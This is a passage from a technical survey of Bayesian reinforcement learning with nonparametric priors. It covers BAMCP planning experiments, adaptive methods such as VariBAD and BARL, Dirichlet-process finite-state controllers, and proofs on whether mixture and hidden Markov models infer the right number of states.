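Tasks were also generated from the model itself to test the agent when its prior is exactly right, which real data cannot do. Each task shows three cues and offers three arms, and the agent can pull any of them once or leave. An arm gives a reward of 5, 2, 0, −1 or −10, all equally likely beforehand. The average is −0.8, so an agent that looks only at average rewards would never pull an arm. Tasks in the same cluster have similar cues and rewards, so what the agent learns from a pull can help it in later tasks. The concentration parameter α ranged from 0.1 to 10, and at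 γ = 0.96 BAMCP ran 60,000 simulations for each of 120 steps.

The value of exploring depends on α. The tenth task comes from a new cluster with probability 1% if α = 0.1 and 53% if α = 10. At low α, BAMCP explored and earned a positive return. As α rose, it skipped more tasks and its return fell toward 0. Thompson sampling explored too much at every setting and did worst when there were many clusters. In the limiting case where every task comes from a new cluster, each arm still has a 2/5 chance of a positive payoff in a sampled model. The probability that at least one of the three arms has a positive payoff in the sampled model is 1 − (3/5)³, or 78%, so the agent pulls an arm in most tasks and learns nothing useful for the next one.

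When BAMCP had to infer α, it skipped more tasks but lost only a little reward. It also explored more at γ = 0.96 than at 0.95. Both adjustments follow from planning over beliefs. Thompson sampling would not make the second adjustment here, because it ignores the value of information whatever the value of γ.

A last variant gives each task internal structure. An oil company inspects a series of sites. At each one it can move on or choose one of two ways to prepare the ground, which leads to gas or oil, and then one of two ways to extract it. The site then yields a reward of +1 or −1.5. The results resembled those for the bandits, with BAMCP more cautious than Thompson sampling in choosing sites and in developing them.

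These experiments are the best evidence that deep planning and a Dirichlet-process prior can work together, but their hidden structure is simpler than an infinite POMDP's. In an infinite POMDP, the next hidden state depends on the current one and on the agent's action, so the agent has to infer a whole sequence of hidden states, whereas the next mushroom's cluster depends on neither. *Better Optimism By Bayes* describes the infinite POMDP's search as rather limited in depth but does not apply BAMCP to that model.

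### Training an agent to adapt

An agent can learn in advance how to explore instead of searching before every action. VariBAD (Luisa Zintgraf and colleagues, 2020) trains on many related tasks. One neural network compresses the agent's experience of a new task into an approximate belief about which kind of task it is, and a second network chooses actions based on that belief. However, the belief is a distribution over vectors of fixed length, and the training tasks determine what it can represent.

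*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that solve mathematics problems. Its method, BARL, samples several candidate answers to a problem and treats each as a hypothesis about which answer earns the reward. Training rewards steps of reasoning according to the model's current belief in each candidate, and lowers a candidate's weight when it does not fit the rewards observed so far. This encourages the model to drop a failing approach and try another.

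The theoretical argument for BARL uses a binary tree in which one leaf, equally likely to be any of them, has a reward of 1. With four leaves, a policy that cannot react to feedback finds the reward with probability 1/4, and each further level halves that probability. An adaptive policy can go back after a wrong leaf and try others until it finds the reward, so its advantage grows exponentially with depth. The argument assumes that the agent sees the reward at each leaf and can go back without penalty. At test time a language model sees no rewards, so it has to judge for itself whether a line of reasoning has failed. In experiments with models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, BARL beat standard reinforcement learning on several benchmarks and used up to 50% fewer tokens (word fragments) than the common method GRPO. BARL's set of hypotheses is a finite list of sampled answers.

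### Newer tree searches

Recent work has improved tree search's guarantees and its handling of beliefs, but the finite-time bounds that Kong and Indelman proved for POMCP-style search are still loose in practice. In their test, rewards lay between 0 and 1 and the search looked three steps ahead, so no value could exceed about 2.9. With 5,000 simulations, the 90% confidence bound on the error was 2.0.

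*A Bayesian Approach to Online Planning* (Greshler, Ben Eli and colleagues, 2024) uses Thompson sampling within the search to decide which branch to examine next. Over-optimism does little harm there, since a bad action in a simulation wastes only computing time. The paper's bound on the search's regret is smaller when prior knowledge already narrows down which branch is best. On computer-generated mazes, the method searched much more effectively than ordinary tree search when it had accurate uncertainty estimates, but it lost this advantage when the estimates were learned by two popular methods. The method requires a known, deterministic model.

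POMCP represents the belief at each node by the hidden states of the simulations that passed through it, and these sets can shrink to a few distinct states. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a learned vector from which a neural network can generate new states. The vector has to preserve more than averages. For example, suppose each of two cells contains an object with probability 1/2. An action rewarded only when both cells are occupied is never rewarded if exactly one is occupied, but is rewarded half the time if the cells are either both occupied or both empty. On six versions of three standard problems, the new method was always competitive or best, while each of four rivals fell far behind at least once. The method needs the rules of the POMDP, including its states, as input.

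Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, extend BAMCP to goals such as "reach A, then B, and never enter C". A small automaton tracks progress toward the goal, and the search stops early when the goal becomes impossible. The extended method satisfied such goals much more often than ordinary BAMCP. For discrete problems, the model is again a table of Dirichlet counts over a fixed list of states.

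| Method | Does the agent see the state? | Is the number of states unlimited? | Does it plan over its own learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOSS with clustered states | Yes | No, only the number of clusters | No |
| PSRL with Goo and Hong's bound | Yes | No | No |
| Thompson sampling for queues | Yes | Yes, but all known in advance | No |
| BAMCP on the infinite grid | Yes | Yes, but all known in advance | Yes |
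| BAMCP on mushrooms and bandits | All but the cluster | Yes, for the hidden clusters | Yes |
| Hau and Abate's search, discrete case | Yes | No | Yes |
| Belief Embedding Tree Search | No | No | No, the rules are known |
| Infinite POMDP | No | Yes | For about three steps |

The infinite POMDP is the only entry that learns both the number of hidden states and how actions move the agent between them, but it has the shallowest search of the entries whose planning accounts for future learning. Root sampling could in principle deepen that search. Each run of the beam sampler yields a model and a path of hidden states up to the present, and a simulation could start from that model and the last state on the path. With lazy sampling, a simulated agent that left the known states would enter a new state with its own transition, observation and reward probabilities, instead of the averaged catch-all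 state. The search could then count the value of discovering a good state and returning to it.

The main obstacle is the number of samples required. In the mushroom experiments, the program ran a couple of Gibbs sweeps between simulations. At that rate, 60,000 simulations would take about 120,000 sweeps per decision, and each beam-sampling sweep covers the agent's entire history. Doshi-Velez's agent used only about 150 sweeps per 100 steps. The mushroom experiments also used a pool of stored samples that the program renewed gradually. Such a pool would reduce the computation, but reusing the same few models across simulations would again limit how much the search can learn.

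## Learning controllers of unbounded size, 2010–2015

An agent can avoid deep search by learning a policy directly instead of learning a model and then solving it. In a partially observable environment, the policy needs memory, but how much is not known in advance. From 2010, researchers therefore put nonparametric priors on the policy's memory, so that the memory could grow with experience, as the set of hidden states does in the infinite POMDP.

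### A controller for the tiger problem

A finite-state controller is a policy with a limited memory. It consists of

- a finite set of memory nodes, including a starting node,
- a rule that gives the action for each node, or for each pair of node and latest observation,
- a rule that gives the next node for each pair of node and observation.

Both rules can be stochastic. According to *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025), these controllers are popular because they are small and work without a belief or a full history.

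In the tiger problem, three nodes are enough for one round. The agent listens once, starting from "Even", and then follows this table:

| Node | After a sound from the left | After a sound from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Listen, go to "Left ahead" | Listen, go to "Right ahead" |
| Left ahead | Open the right-hand door | Listen, go to "Even" |
| Right ahead | Listen, go to "Even" | Open the left-hand door |

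The controller opens a door once it has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other, as the best belief-based policy does, but without calculating probabilities. For repeated play it needs a fourth node that ignores the sound after a door opens, because that sound carries no information.

A controller that is too small can do badly. If each node has a single fixed action, a three-node controller has only one node for listening and one for each door, so the agent opens a door after the first sound and loses 7.5 per round on average. If hearing is only 65% accurate, the required margin is five sounds, and even the smaller design in the table needs nine nodes for a single round. The right size therefore depends on facts the agent has not yet learned. Some problems have no exact finite solution, but *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) notes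 that a controller with infinitely many nodes can represent any policy.

### Learning from an expert's choices

A controller takes in observations and produces actions, the reverse of a POMDP. Doshi-Velez, Wingate and colleagues used this symmetry in *Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Priors for Reinforcement Learning* (2010) to turn the infinite POMDP into a prior over controllers. The prior favors controllers that mostly use a few nodes, and the infinite POMDP's beam sampler learns them from recorded behavior.

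The behavior came from an expert who knew the world. An agent's own exploratory actions reveal nothing about the world except through their results, but an expert's choices are evidence in themselves, because a good policy depends on how the world works. The joint prior over a world m and the expert's policy π is

p(m, π) ∝ g(m) × h(π) × f(π, m)

where g favors worlds with few hidden states, h favors controllers with few nodes, and f measures how well the policy suits the world. Suppose two worlds fit the agent's experience equally well, but the best policy needs three nodes in one and thirty in the other. The joint prior favors the world with the three-node policy, so it prefers worlds that are easy to control as well as simple.

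The researchers tried three ways of computing with this idea:

- *Reweighting* samples worlds as usual and gives more weight to those whose best policy matches the expert's actions. It has no preference for simple policies.
- *Separate sampling* draws worlds and controllers independently, and weights each world by the rewards that the sampled controllers would earn in it.
- *Joint sampling* alternates between the two. It redraws the controller given the current world and the expert's actions, and then proposes a new world, which it is more likely to accept if the controller earns more there. At first it enforces this match loosely, so that neither part settles too early.

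These agents still learned and solved models, and the prior on controllers only changed which models they considered probable. They acted by the weighted stochastic rule, drawing one model according to its weight and following its solution.

The main test covered ten problems, with ten runs of 2,500 steps on each. During each run, the chance of receiving an expert's episode rose to 37.5%, then fell to zero for the last quarter. All the agents received these episodes, but the infinite POMDP and EM treated them as ordinary experience. The table gives the final rewards.

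| Problem | Infinite POMDP | EM | Reweighting | Separate sampling | Joint sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | −20 | −20 | −10 | −2.3 | 1.6 |
| Network | −11 | −4.7 | −12 | −0.4 | 11 |
| Shuttle | 0.17 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Follow | −5.9 | −5.0 | −3.1 | −1.4 | −1.1 |
| Gridworld | −1.3 | −2.1 | 0.53 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Hallway | 0.001 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| Beach | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
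| Rocksample | −1.6 | −2.0 | −0.53 | −1.3 | 1.2 |
| Tag | −9.4 | −9.1 | −2.8 | −4.1 | −1.7 |
| Image search | −5.0 | −5.0 | −3.6 | −4.2 | 13 |

Joint sampling did best on every problem except beach. The image-search problem has 16,321 hidden states, so joint sampling's success there supports the argument that a large world can have a simple good policy. The researchers concluded that expert data never reduced performance, but on beach both reweighting and separate sampling did worse than the infinite POMDP, so that conclusion holds only if the gap is noise. The runs were also a third as long as those in the later twelve-problem study, and shorter runs favor methods that get extra information early.

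The preference for simple policies also helped without an expert. In a gridworld where each square had an irrelevant color, the best policy was to go east until hitting a wall and then go south. The infinite POMDP inferred many states to account for the colors and could not learn any of them well. Separate sampling learned faster, but the excess states also hindered joint sampling. In a simulated snake robot with a 40-dimensional state, demonstrations from a good but suboptimal planner still improved learning. Doshi-Velez later reported that joint sampling remained sensitive to how quickly it tightened the match between world and policy.

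### Scoring controllers by reward

The infinite regionalized policy representation of Liu and colleagues (2011) has no model of the world. Its memory nodes, called decision states, have the same kind of prior as the states of the infinite POMDP, except that the next node depends on the latest observation as well as the action. Each node has its own distribution over actions, with a Dirichlet prior.

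Bayes' rule also needs a likelihood, and without an expert to imitate, the probability of the recorded actions is no guide to what the agent should do. Liu and colleagues use an estimate of the reward a controller would earn. For a controller Θ and K recorded episodes, it is

V(Θ) = (1/K) Σₖ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ × [probability of the actions up to t under Θ] / [their probability under the policy that produced them]

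The ratio corrects for data collected under a different policy. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem chose each of its three actions with probability 1/3, and in one episode it listened twice and then opened the right-hand door. At the third step, the ratio is 27 for a controller certain to make those choices and 0 for one certain to make any other sequence of choices. Over ten steps, the ratio for a perfect match is 59,049, but on average only one random episode in 59,049 matches. The estimate is correct in the long run, but with limited data a few episodes can dominate it. The method also requires nonnegative rewards, so a designer would have to add 100 to every reward in the tiger problem.

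Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this use of Bayes' rule is nonstandard, since V(Θ) is not the probability of any data. As a result, the exact posterior does not concentrate on the best controller. If two controllers are equally probable beforehand and have long-run values of 10 and 9, their posterior odds approach only 10 to 9 as the agent records more episodes. The inferred number of nodes is therefore not an estimate of a true quantity in the usual sense. The algorithm repeatedly reweights the recorded rewards, assigns the steps before each reward to nodes, and updates the counts in proportion to that reward. This gradually shifts the controller toward behavior that was rewarded. A reserve node represents all the unused ones. When the algorithm assigns experience to this node, it becomes an ordinary node and a new reserve node replaces it.

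For each node, the agent also keeps a tally u₀ of the rewards that followed visits to it. In that node it explores, meaning it takes a random action, with an average probability of u₁/(u₀ + u₁), where the designer chooses u₁. With u₁ = 2, the agent always explores in a node with a tally of 0 and explores 5% of the time on average in a node with a tally of 38. The reserve node has a tally of 0, so the agent explores whenever its experience fits none of the existing nodes.

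Liu and colleagues proved that if the controller's value falls short of the best by more than ε, the probability of exploring during an episode exceeds (1 − γ)ε/R_max, where R_max is the largest reward. For example, if the shortfall is more than 10% of the largest possible discounted total, the agent has a more than 10% chance of exploring in each episode. The theorem requires u₁ to be large enough that the agent stops exploring only where its policy is already nearly optimal, but the proof does not show how to calculate a sufficient u₁.

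In their experiments on a small maze, u₁ = 2 led to the best policy after 1,000 episodes. With u₁ = 20 the agent reached that policy more slowly, and with u₁ = 200 it was too slow to reach it in that time. With u₁ = 0.2 it soon stopped exploring and settled on a worse policy. An agent that explored at the same average rate, but regardless of history, also did much worse.

On the hallway and tag problems, the method earned more reward than fixed-size controllers with 5 to 50 nodes, and its number of nodes grew with experience. It also beat the infinite POMDP, but that comparison is weaker because the infinite POMDP's results came from the 2010 experiments, which had only a small fraction as many interactions as the new ones.

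### Controllers for teams

Controllers are especially useful when several agents share a reward but each sees only its own observations, because no single agent can compute the team's belief. *Stick-Breaking Policy Learning in Dec-POMDPs* (Liu, Amato and colleagues, 2015) gave each agent a controller of unbounded size. The method learns all the controllers together from recorded episodes, and each agent then runs its own.

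They dropped the shared weights and gave each row of next-node probabilities its own stick-breaking prior, which favors low-numbered nodes. Different rows therefore tend to use the same nodes even without a common distribution. This change allows a fast approximate method to replace Gibbs sampling. The method's computation grows in proportion to the number of agents and does not depend on the number of states in the world.

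The main baseline was Monte Carlo EM, which also learns from episodes but uses controllers of a fixed size, here three nodes. The table shows discounted rewards, with the average number of inferred nodes in brackets. The last column gives the rewards of a planner that is given the rules in advance.

| Problem | Stick-breaking, run to a fixed number of iterations | Stick-breaking, same time as EM | Monte Carlo EM | Planner with known rules |
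|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent tiger | −18.63 (6) | −19.42 (8) | −32.31 | 13.45 |
| Broadcast | 9.20 (2) | 9.27 (2) | 9.15 | 9.27 |
| Recycling robots | 31.26 (3) | 25.16 (2) | 30.78 | 31.93 |
| Box pushing | 77.65 (14) | 58.27 (9) | 59.95 | 224.43 |
| Mars rovers | 20.62 (5) | 15.2 (6) | 8.16 | 26.94 |

The stick-breaking method beat Monte Carlo EM on all five problems when it could run longer, but on only three when both had equal time. Its result on the tiger problem is poor in absolute terms, since two agents that only listened would get −20 at the benchmark's usual discount factor of 0.9.

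On the rover problem, the stick-breaking method inferred about five nodes from 300 episodes. EM given that number of nodes still produced widely varying results because it often got stuck in local optima. The actions in the 300 episodes were partly random and partly chosen by a planner that knew the rules, so neither method learned entirely from scratch.

In the last test, 100 agents controlled traffic lights on a 10 × 10 grid of intersections, a problem with about 10²⁰ possible states. The stick-breaking method earned the most reward when it learned from episodes generated by a hand-written rule. When it started from random actions and explored on its own, it overtook Monte Carlo EM within a few iterations and used fewer nodes.

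### Recognising a policy from its effects

Šošić, Zoubir and Koeppl (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Policy Recognition and State Representation Learning*, infer an expert's policy from an observed sequence of states, without seeing the actions. They assume that the observer knows the effects of each action. Their controllers have no memory. Each is a distribution over actions, and a Chinese restaurant process groups the states that share a controller.

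An ordinary CRP does not use the locations of the states, which is a drawback when nearby states probably need similar actions. The distance-dependent CRP links each state i to another state j with probability proportional to a decreasing function of the distance between them, or to itself with probability proportional to ν. States connected by a chain of links form a cluster.

In the main test, an agent circled the origin using eight local controllers in sixteen regions, and the program was given ten paths of 100 steps each. A finite mixture that was given the true number of controllers but ignored location did hardly better than an untrained model. Over 100 repetitions, the distance-dependent model predicted best, and its posterior over the number of controllers peaked at eight.

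On a grid version with 441 states, it also beat two methods that explain behavior by inferring a reward for each state, because no such reward produces circular motion. When the expert was maximizing a simple reward, one of those methods did best with little data. Such methods can also use the same prior for a different purpose, clustering demonstrations by the expert's goals.

### What a controller cannot reuse

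Learning a controller directly replaces planning with a table lookup, but the agent learns less that it can reuse when the task changes. Suppose the penalty for meeting the tiger fell from 100 to 5. An agent with a model would still know how accurate its hearing is, and could work out that it should open a door after a single sound. The controller's table records only when to open a door under the old penalty. Its designer would have to collect new episodes, or rescore the old ones if their rewards can be recalculated.

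The value estimate makes this worse. If an agent with a model has tried listening and opening doors in separate episodes, it can combine what it learned into a plan that it has never carried out. But the value estimate for a controller relies on recorded episodes that resemble the controller's behavior from the first step. Good demonstrations therefore help a great deal, and long tasks are hard to learn from random data.

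### Controllers in 2026

Recent methods often train a neural network first and then extract a controller from it. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues use a fast simulator of a known POMDP to train a recurrent network, whose memory is a list of continuous numbers. They then build a small controller that imitates the network and calculate the controller's exact value, which is impractical to do for the network.

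Two methods extract the controllers. An algorithm called Alergia starts with a tree of recorded histories and merges nodes whose futures are statistically indistinguishable, so the data determine the controller's size. The other method uses a second network, and the designer chooses its number of memory nodes. On seven problems with between 4,800 and 520,000 states, Alergia's controllers averaged 4 to 20 nodes. The designer-sized controllers had three nodes and did as well or better on most problems. On the largest, a drone problem, both reached the goal with probability 0.58, compared with 0.40 for the established planner SAYNT. SAYNT was clearly better on one of the smaller problems. A few nodes are enough partly because the action can depend on the latest observation as well as the node.

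Both extraction methods determine the controller's size after the policy has been learned, either by a setting or by a series of statistical tests, and neither uses a Dirichlet process. In the methods of 2010 to 2015, the prior influenced the controller's size during learning.

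## Whether the inferred number of states is right, 2013–2026

Infinite hidden Markov models and infinite POMDPs adapt their size to the data, but this does not guarantee that they find the true number of states. Statisticians call a model consistent for the number of states if the posterior probability of the true number approaches 1 as data accumulate. They have mostly studied this property for Dirichlet process mixtures, in which the order of the items does not matter. The inferred number can have practical consequences. For example, biologists have used these mixtures to infer the number of distinct populations in genetic samples from 216 impalas, and such results can influence conservation policy.

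### One cluster and a stray customer

Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, proved that a Dirichlet-process mixture can infer the wrong number of clusters even in a very simple case. All the readings come from one normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model is given the correct standard deviation and has a standard normal prior on each cluster's mean, and α is 1. The posterior probability of one cluster, the correct number, still goes to 0 as readings accumulate.

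The Chinese restaurant process helps to explain why. The probability that all n customers share a table is α(n − 1)!, divided by α(α + 1)…(α + n − 1). The probability that one particular customer sits alone while the rest share a table is α²(n − 2)!, divided by the same product. Any of the n customers could be the one who sits alone, so the "one stray" arrangements together have

n × α²(n − 2)! / [α(n − 1)!] = αn / (n − 1)

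times the probability of a single table. With α = 1 this is 1.01 for 100 customers and almost exactly 1 for a million. Each such arrangement becomes less probable as the restaurant fills, but the number of them grows at the same rate.

The readings do not settle whether there is a stray reading in a cluster of its own either. With a lot of data, the predictive distribution for a new reading is normal with variance 1 in the large cluster and variance 2 in a new cluster. A reading of 0 is 0.71 times as probable in a cluster of its own as in the large one, a reading of 2 is 1.9 times as probable, and a reading of 3 is 6.7 times as probable. This ratio averages exactly 1 over readings from the true distribution, so the posterior odds of one stray reading against none stay near α.

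The same reasoning applies to stray groups of two, three or more. For large n, their prior odds are α/2, α/3 and so on, and the average ratio is again 1. The total, α(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), grows without limit, which drives the probability of a single cluster to 0. But it grows slowly, and with α = 1, the first ten terms add up to 2.9 and it takes about 12,000 to reach 10.

Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, extended the result to Pitman–Yor mixtures with fixed parameters and to many kinds of data, showing that the posterior probability of the true number stays below a limit less than 1. They attribute this more to the prior on cluster sizes than to the prior on the number of clusters. If 100 customers occupy two tables, the smaller table has only one customer 20% of the time and five or fewer 45% of the time, so the prior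 always allows tiny extra clusters. Miller and Harrison think it is a mistake to use the Dirichlet process to count components, but they do not regard this behavior as a defect of the process, which estimates the overall distribution of the data very well.

### How large the extra clusters are

*Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) noted that the practical damage was hard to judge because nobody knew how fast the inferred number of clusters diverged. Ascolani (2026) found the rate in *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures*. If the data come from K components of the assumed shape and α is fixed and large enough, the number of clusters grows in proportion to α log n, as it does under the prior. But the share of the data outside the K largest clusters shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n for any α. When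 n grows from 10,000 to a million, that share falls roughly tenfold, while the number of clusters grows by half.

A Dirichlet process mixture can thus get the number of clusters wrong while estimating almost everything else correctly. Ascolani concludes that the number of clusters is a peculiar summary of a grouping. The theorem also implies that, in programs that cap the number of components, any cap of at least K gives equally good estimates of the components and their weights. Reproducing the exact posterior over groupings, however, requires a cap that grows with log n.

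### Two ways to recover the right number

Miller and Harrison assumed a fixed α, but many statisticians put a prior on it. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues proved in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (2022) that using a prior can restore consistency. When the data support few clusters, the posterior for α moves toward 0, which makes stray clusters less likely. With a flat prior on α, the posterior mean of α is about 0.2 when 100 items are all in one cluster, and about 0.07 when a million are.

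Their theorem has demanding conditions:

- The prior on α has a density that behaves like a power of α near 0 and has a thin enough upper tail.
- The components have the assumed shape, which is positive on a bounded interval and zero elsewhere.
- The components are so far apart that they do not overlap.

For a single uniform component, the proof needs a prior on α with a tail at least as thin as a gamma distribution's with rate 38. A gamma prior with that rate and shape 1 has a mean of 0.026, much smaller than the values of α that people usually choose. For normal components, the consistency proof covers only the artificial case where every reading has the same value.

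The other remedy is to use a finite mixture with a prior on the number of components. Suppose one and two components are equally likely beforehand, and all divisions of the weight between two components are equally likely. With two components, every split of 100 items, from 0–100 to 100–0, then has probability 1/101. A 99–1 split has probability 2/101, or about 2%, because either component can be the small one. With one component, all 100 items are certain to be together, so the odds of one stray item against none are about 2% instead of about 100%, and they shrink in proportion to 1/n as the number of items n grows.

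*Consistency of mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (Miller, 2022) proves that these models find the right number of components for almost all true parameter values, provided that different mixtures always produce different distributions of data. Any exceptions have a total volume of zero, but the theorem cannot identify them. Fitting these models need not be harder than fitting a Dirichlet process mixture, since Miller and Harrison found that nearly the same sampler works for both.

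Both remedies assume that the components have exactly the right shape. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved that if the shape is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of any particular number goes to 0 as data accumulate. Suppose one cluster is slightly lopsided, so that a single normal curve gives each reading 1% less probability, on average, than two normal curves do. After 100 readings the evidence favors two curves by a factor of 2.7, and after 1,000, by a factor of 23,000. With still more data, three curves will beat two. On gene-expression data, the posterior seemed to settle on a definite number at each sample size, but the number rose as they added data. Miller advises "extreme skepticism" about any inferred number of components.

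### Hidden Markov models

None of these theorems covers hidden Markov models, where successive observations depend on one another. Gassiat and Rousseau (2012), in *About the posterior distribution in hidden Markov models*, gave the first proof that a Bayesian estimate of the number of states can be consistent. Their models are finite, and the proof requires every transition in the true model to have positive probability. The tiger problem does not meet this condition, because the tiger never moves while the agent listens.

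Extra states are harder to rule out in a hidden Markov model than in a mixture. If the data are really independent draws from one distribution, a two-state model in which both states produce that distribution fits perfectly. So does a model that almost never leaves its first state, whatever its second state produces. Gassiat and Rousseau exclude such nearly stuck models through the prior. They require the starting counts in each row of the transition matrix to add up to more than k(k − 1 + d), where k is the number of states and d is the number of parameters per observation distribution. With ten states and one parameter each, the total must exceed 100. An infinite hidden Markov model capped at ten states gives each row a total of α, which is typically far less than 100, so the theorem doesn't cover the models that agents typically use. The condition is sufficient for their proof but may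 not be necessary.

The stray-customer calculation suggests that the infinite hidden Markov model is less prone to extra states than a mixture with fixed α. A new state has to come from the oracle, the shared urn, which becomes less likely to produce one as it keeps returning the same state. After T steps in one state, the prior odds of a single brief visit to a new state are roughly λ/log T. With λ = 1 and T = 7,500, that is 11%, compared with about 100% for the mixture with α = 1. This calculation leaves out longer visits and the observations, so it does not prove consistency. *Overfitting hidden Markov models with an unknown number of states* (2016) describes the infinite model as poorly suited to counting states in practice, partly because of the rapid switching that Fox and colleagues' sticky model addresses.

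It may be more useful to ask how many states do any work. Khalil and Leung (2026), in *Model Order Selection for Overparameterized Hidden Markov Models*, note that extra states can be nearly empty, can split one real condition among them, or can duplicate one another. They first compute an effective count, 1/Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of time in state k. They then adjust it for similarity:

1 / Σᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ Sᵢⱼ

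Sᵢⱼ is 1 if states i and j have the same observations and transitions, and 0 if they have nothing in common. A model that spends half its time in one state and a quarter in each of two others that are identical to each other has three states, an effective count of 2.67 and an adjusted count of 2.

Khalil and Leung choose a model size by fitting increasingly large models and finding where the adjusted count starts to rise more slowly. On trading data for Microsoft shares, this gave 15 states. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score that rewards fit and penalizes parameters, was best at 30 states, the largest size they tried. Nobody knows the true number for such data, if there is one.

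### Models that no data can separate

A further obstacle in models with actions is that two models with different hidden states may predict exactly the same observations after every sequence of actions. For example, a tiger model with two copies of "tiger on the left" behaves just like the two-state model. Here a smallest model exists, and the probabilities of successive observations can reveal its size. When the agent listens twice, it hears "left, left" and "right, right" with probability 0.3725 each, and "left, right" and "right, left" with probability 0.1275 each. These probabilities form a matrix with first sounds as rows and second sounds as columns. The matrix has rank 2, meaning that neither row is a multiple of the other. A one-state model would make all four probabilities 0.25, which gives a matrix of rank 1.

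*Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (Shaw, Manderson and colleagues, 2026) extends this table to all histories and all possible futures. In general, the table's rank is only a lower bound on the number of states. The two are equal if random exploration keeps returning to every state and the states differ enough in the histories that lead to them and the futures they produce. Under these conditions, the method can recover the tiger problem completely.

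Even with the right number of states, the dynamics may remain ambiguous. Shaw and colleagues constructed two POMDPs that differ in how the agent moves among similar-looking states but give every sequence of observations the same probability, whatever the agent does, so no experiment can tell them apart. If rewards are among the observations, every policy also has the same expected reward in both, so the ambiguity does not affect the agent's performance. It could matter if a designer later attached a new reward to one of the hidden states.

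Some models differ in principle but look the same under the agent's current behavior. In Murjani and Patel's corridor example, the model that remembers the cue has three states and its rival has one. If the agent always waits, the inferred number of states just reflects its prior, even though it visits both of the states that store a cue. If it runs to the end of the corridor and sees the cue again, the odds in favor of three states double, while a single mismatch rules out the three-state model.

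Murjani and Patel describe a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after every late delivery. The planner's records can never show whether lateness persists into the next period, but a single shipment sent straight after a late one would test it. Their algorithm takes two candidate models and a policy, decides whether the policy's data could ever distinguish the models, and if so identifies an informative experiment. It agreed with exhaustive checking on all 3,700 pairs they tried. It requires models with deterministic links and compares only two at a time, whereas a Dirichlet-process prior allows infinitely many.

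In *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026) bound the error in the probabilities of any model that fits nearly as well as the truth, but they assume that the number of states is known. The basic version of their theorem requires that different beliefs predict different observations, that the agent regularly try every action and keep visiting all the states, and that no action erase the differences between states. Opening a door in the tiger problem violates the last condition, because the tiger's new position does not depend on its old one. They also describe a weaker condition that the actions have to meet only together, not individually.

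### Why the infinite POMDP found too few states

The theorems about fixed α show that the inferred number of clusters can be too high with unlimited data. In the 2009 experiments, the infinite POMDP had little data and found about seven states in a gridworld with 26. By the reasoning behind BIC, each extra parameter must raise the logarithm of the data's probability by about half of log n, where n is the number of steps. In a gridworld with four actions and 16 observations, going from seven states to eight adds 116 transition and observation probabilities. After 7,500 steps, the eighth state would have to make the agent's experience about 7% more probable per step, on average. After a million steps, 0.08% would be enough. These figures overstate the requirement, because the infinite POMDP expects most transitions to be rare and penalizes them less, but scarce data still favors fewer states.

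The same prior can therefore lead the agent to merge states early on, as it did in the Lineworld corridor, and to add a few nearly empty ones much later. Ascolani and colleagues proved for mixtures that the probability of too few clusters goes to 0 as data accumulate. The infinite POMDP's average of 2.1 states for the two-state tiger problem would fit a posterior that sometimes includes a small extra state. Where the agent inferred too few states, the sampler may also have contributed, since it tended to stay near the first good explanation it found.

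The benchmarks also avoided the problem that Cai and colleagues identified. Observations in the benchmarks come from short lists, and a Dirichlet prior allows any distribution over a list, so the model cannot assume the wrong form for a state's observation distribution. The problem could arise for a robot with continuous sensor readings. It could also arise for any agent in a world whose rules change, because the model could explain the change only by adding states.

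### When the count matters for acting

An agent chooses actions by predicting observations and rewards, so it needs the true number of states only if a wrong number makes its predictions worse. A small spurious state seldom does much harm. In the tiger problem, if an agent is 97% sure where the tiger is and a spurious state takes 1% of its belief, the agent is still 96% sure, well above the 90% at which opening a door beats listening once. Redundant copies of a large state do more harm, because they split the data and slow down planning. Zhang and colleagues describe it as an open question whether an agent needs accurate transition and observation probabilities to act almost optimally over an unlimited future. Over a fixed number of steps, good predictions of future observations are sometimes enough.

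Too few states can do more harm, because inference under this prior favors distinctions between states by how much they improve prediction, not by how much reward depends on them. The infinite POMDP models reward as another discrete symbol to predict. Suppose a floor is slippery on 2% of days, and a faint smell gives a partial warning. Crossing earns 1 on a dry day and loses 20 on a slippery one. A model with one state for both conditions predicts an average reward of 0.58 for crossing, so it always crosses. The evidence for a second state would be the same whether the loss were 2 or 2,000, because its symbol would appear equally often.

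## Clustering tasks and changing environments, 2007–2026

An agent that faces many tasks can also use a Dirichlet-process prior to learn how many kinds of task there are. For example, a delivery robot may know its exact position but not whether today's floor is dry, wet or icy. The floor's condition is a hidden state that usually lasts a whole trip, and the robot has probably encountered most kinds of floor before. The agent can therefore keep a library of models, one for each kind of task, and use new experience to decide whether to reuse a model or add a new one.

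### Matching a new task to a known class

In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Wilson, Fern and colleagues (2007) studied an agent that faces a sequence of MDPs drawn from an unknown distribution. They modeled that distribution as an infinite mixture, in which each class of MDPs has its own distribution over dynamics and rewards. The agent uses the mixture learned from earlier MDPs as its prior for each new one.

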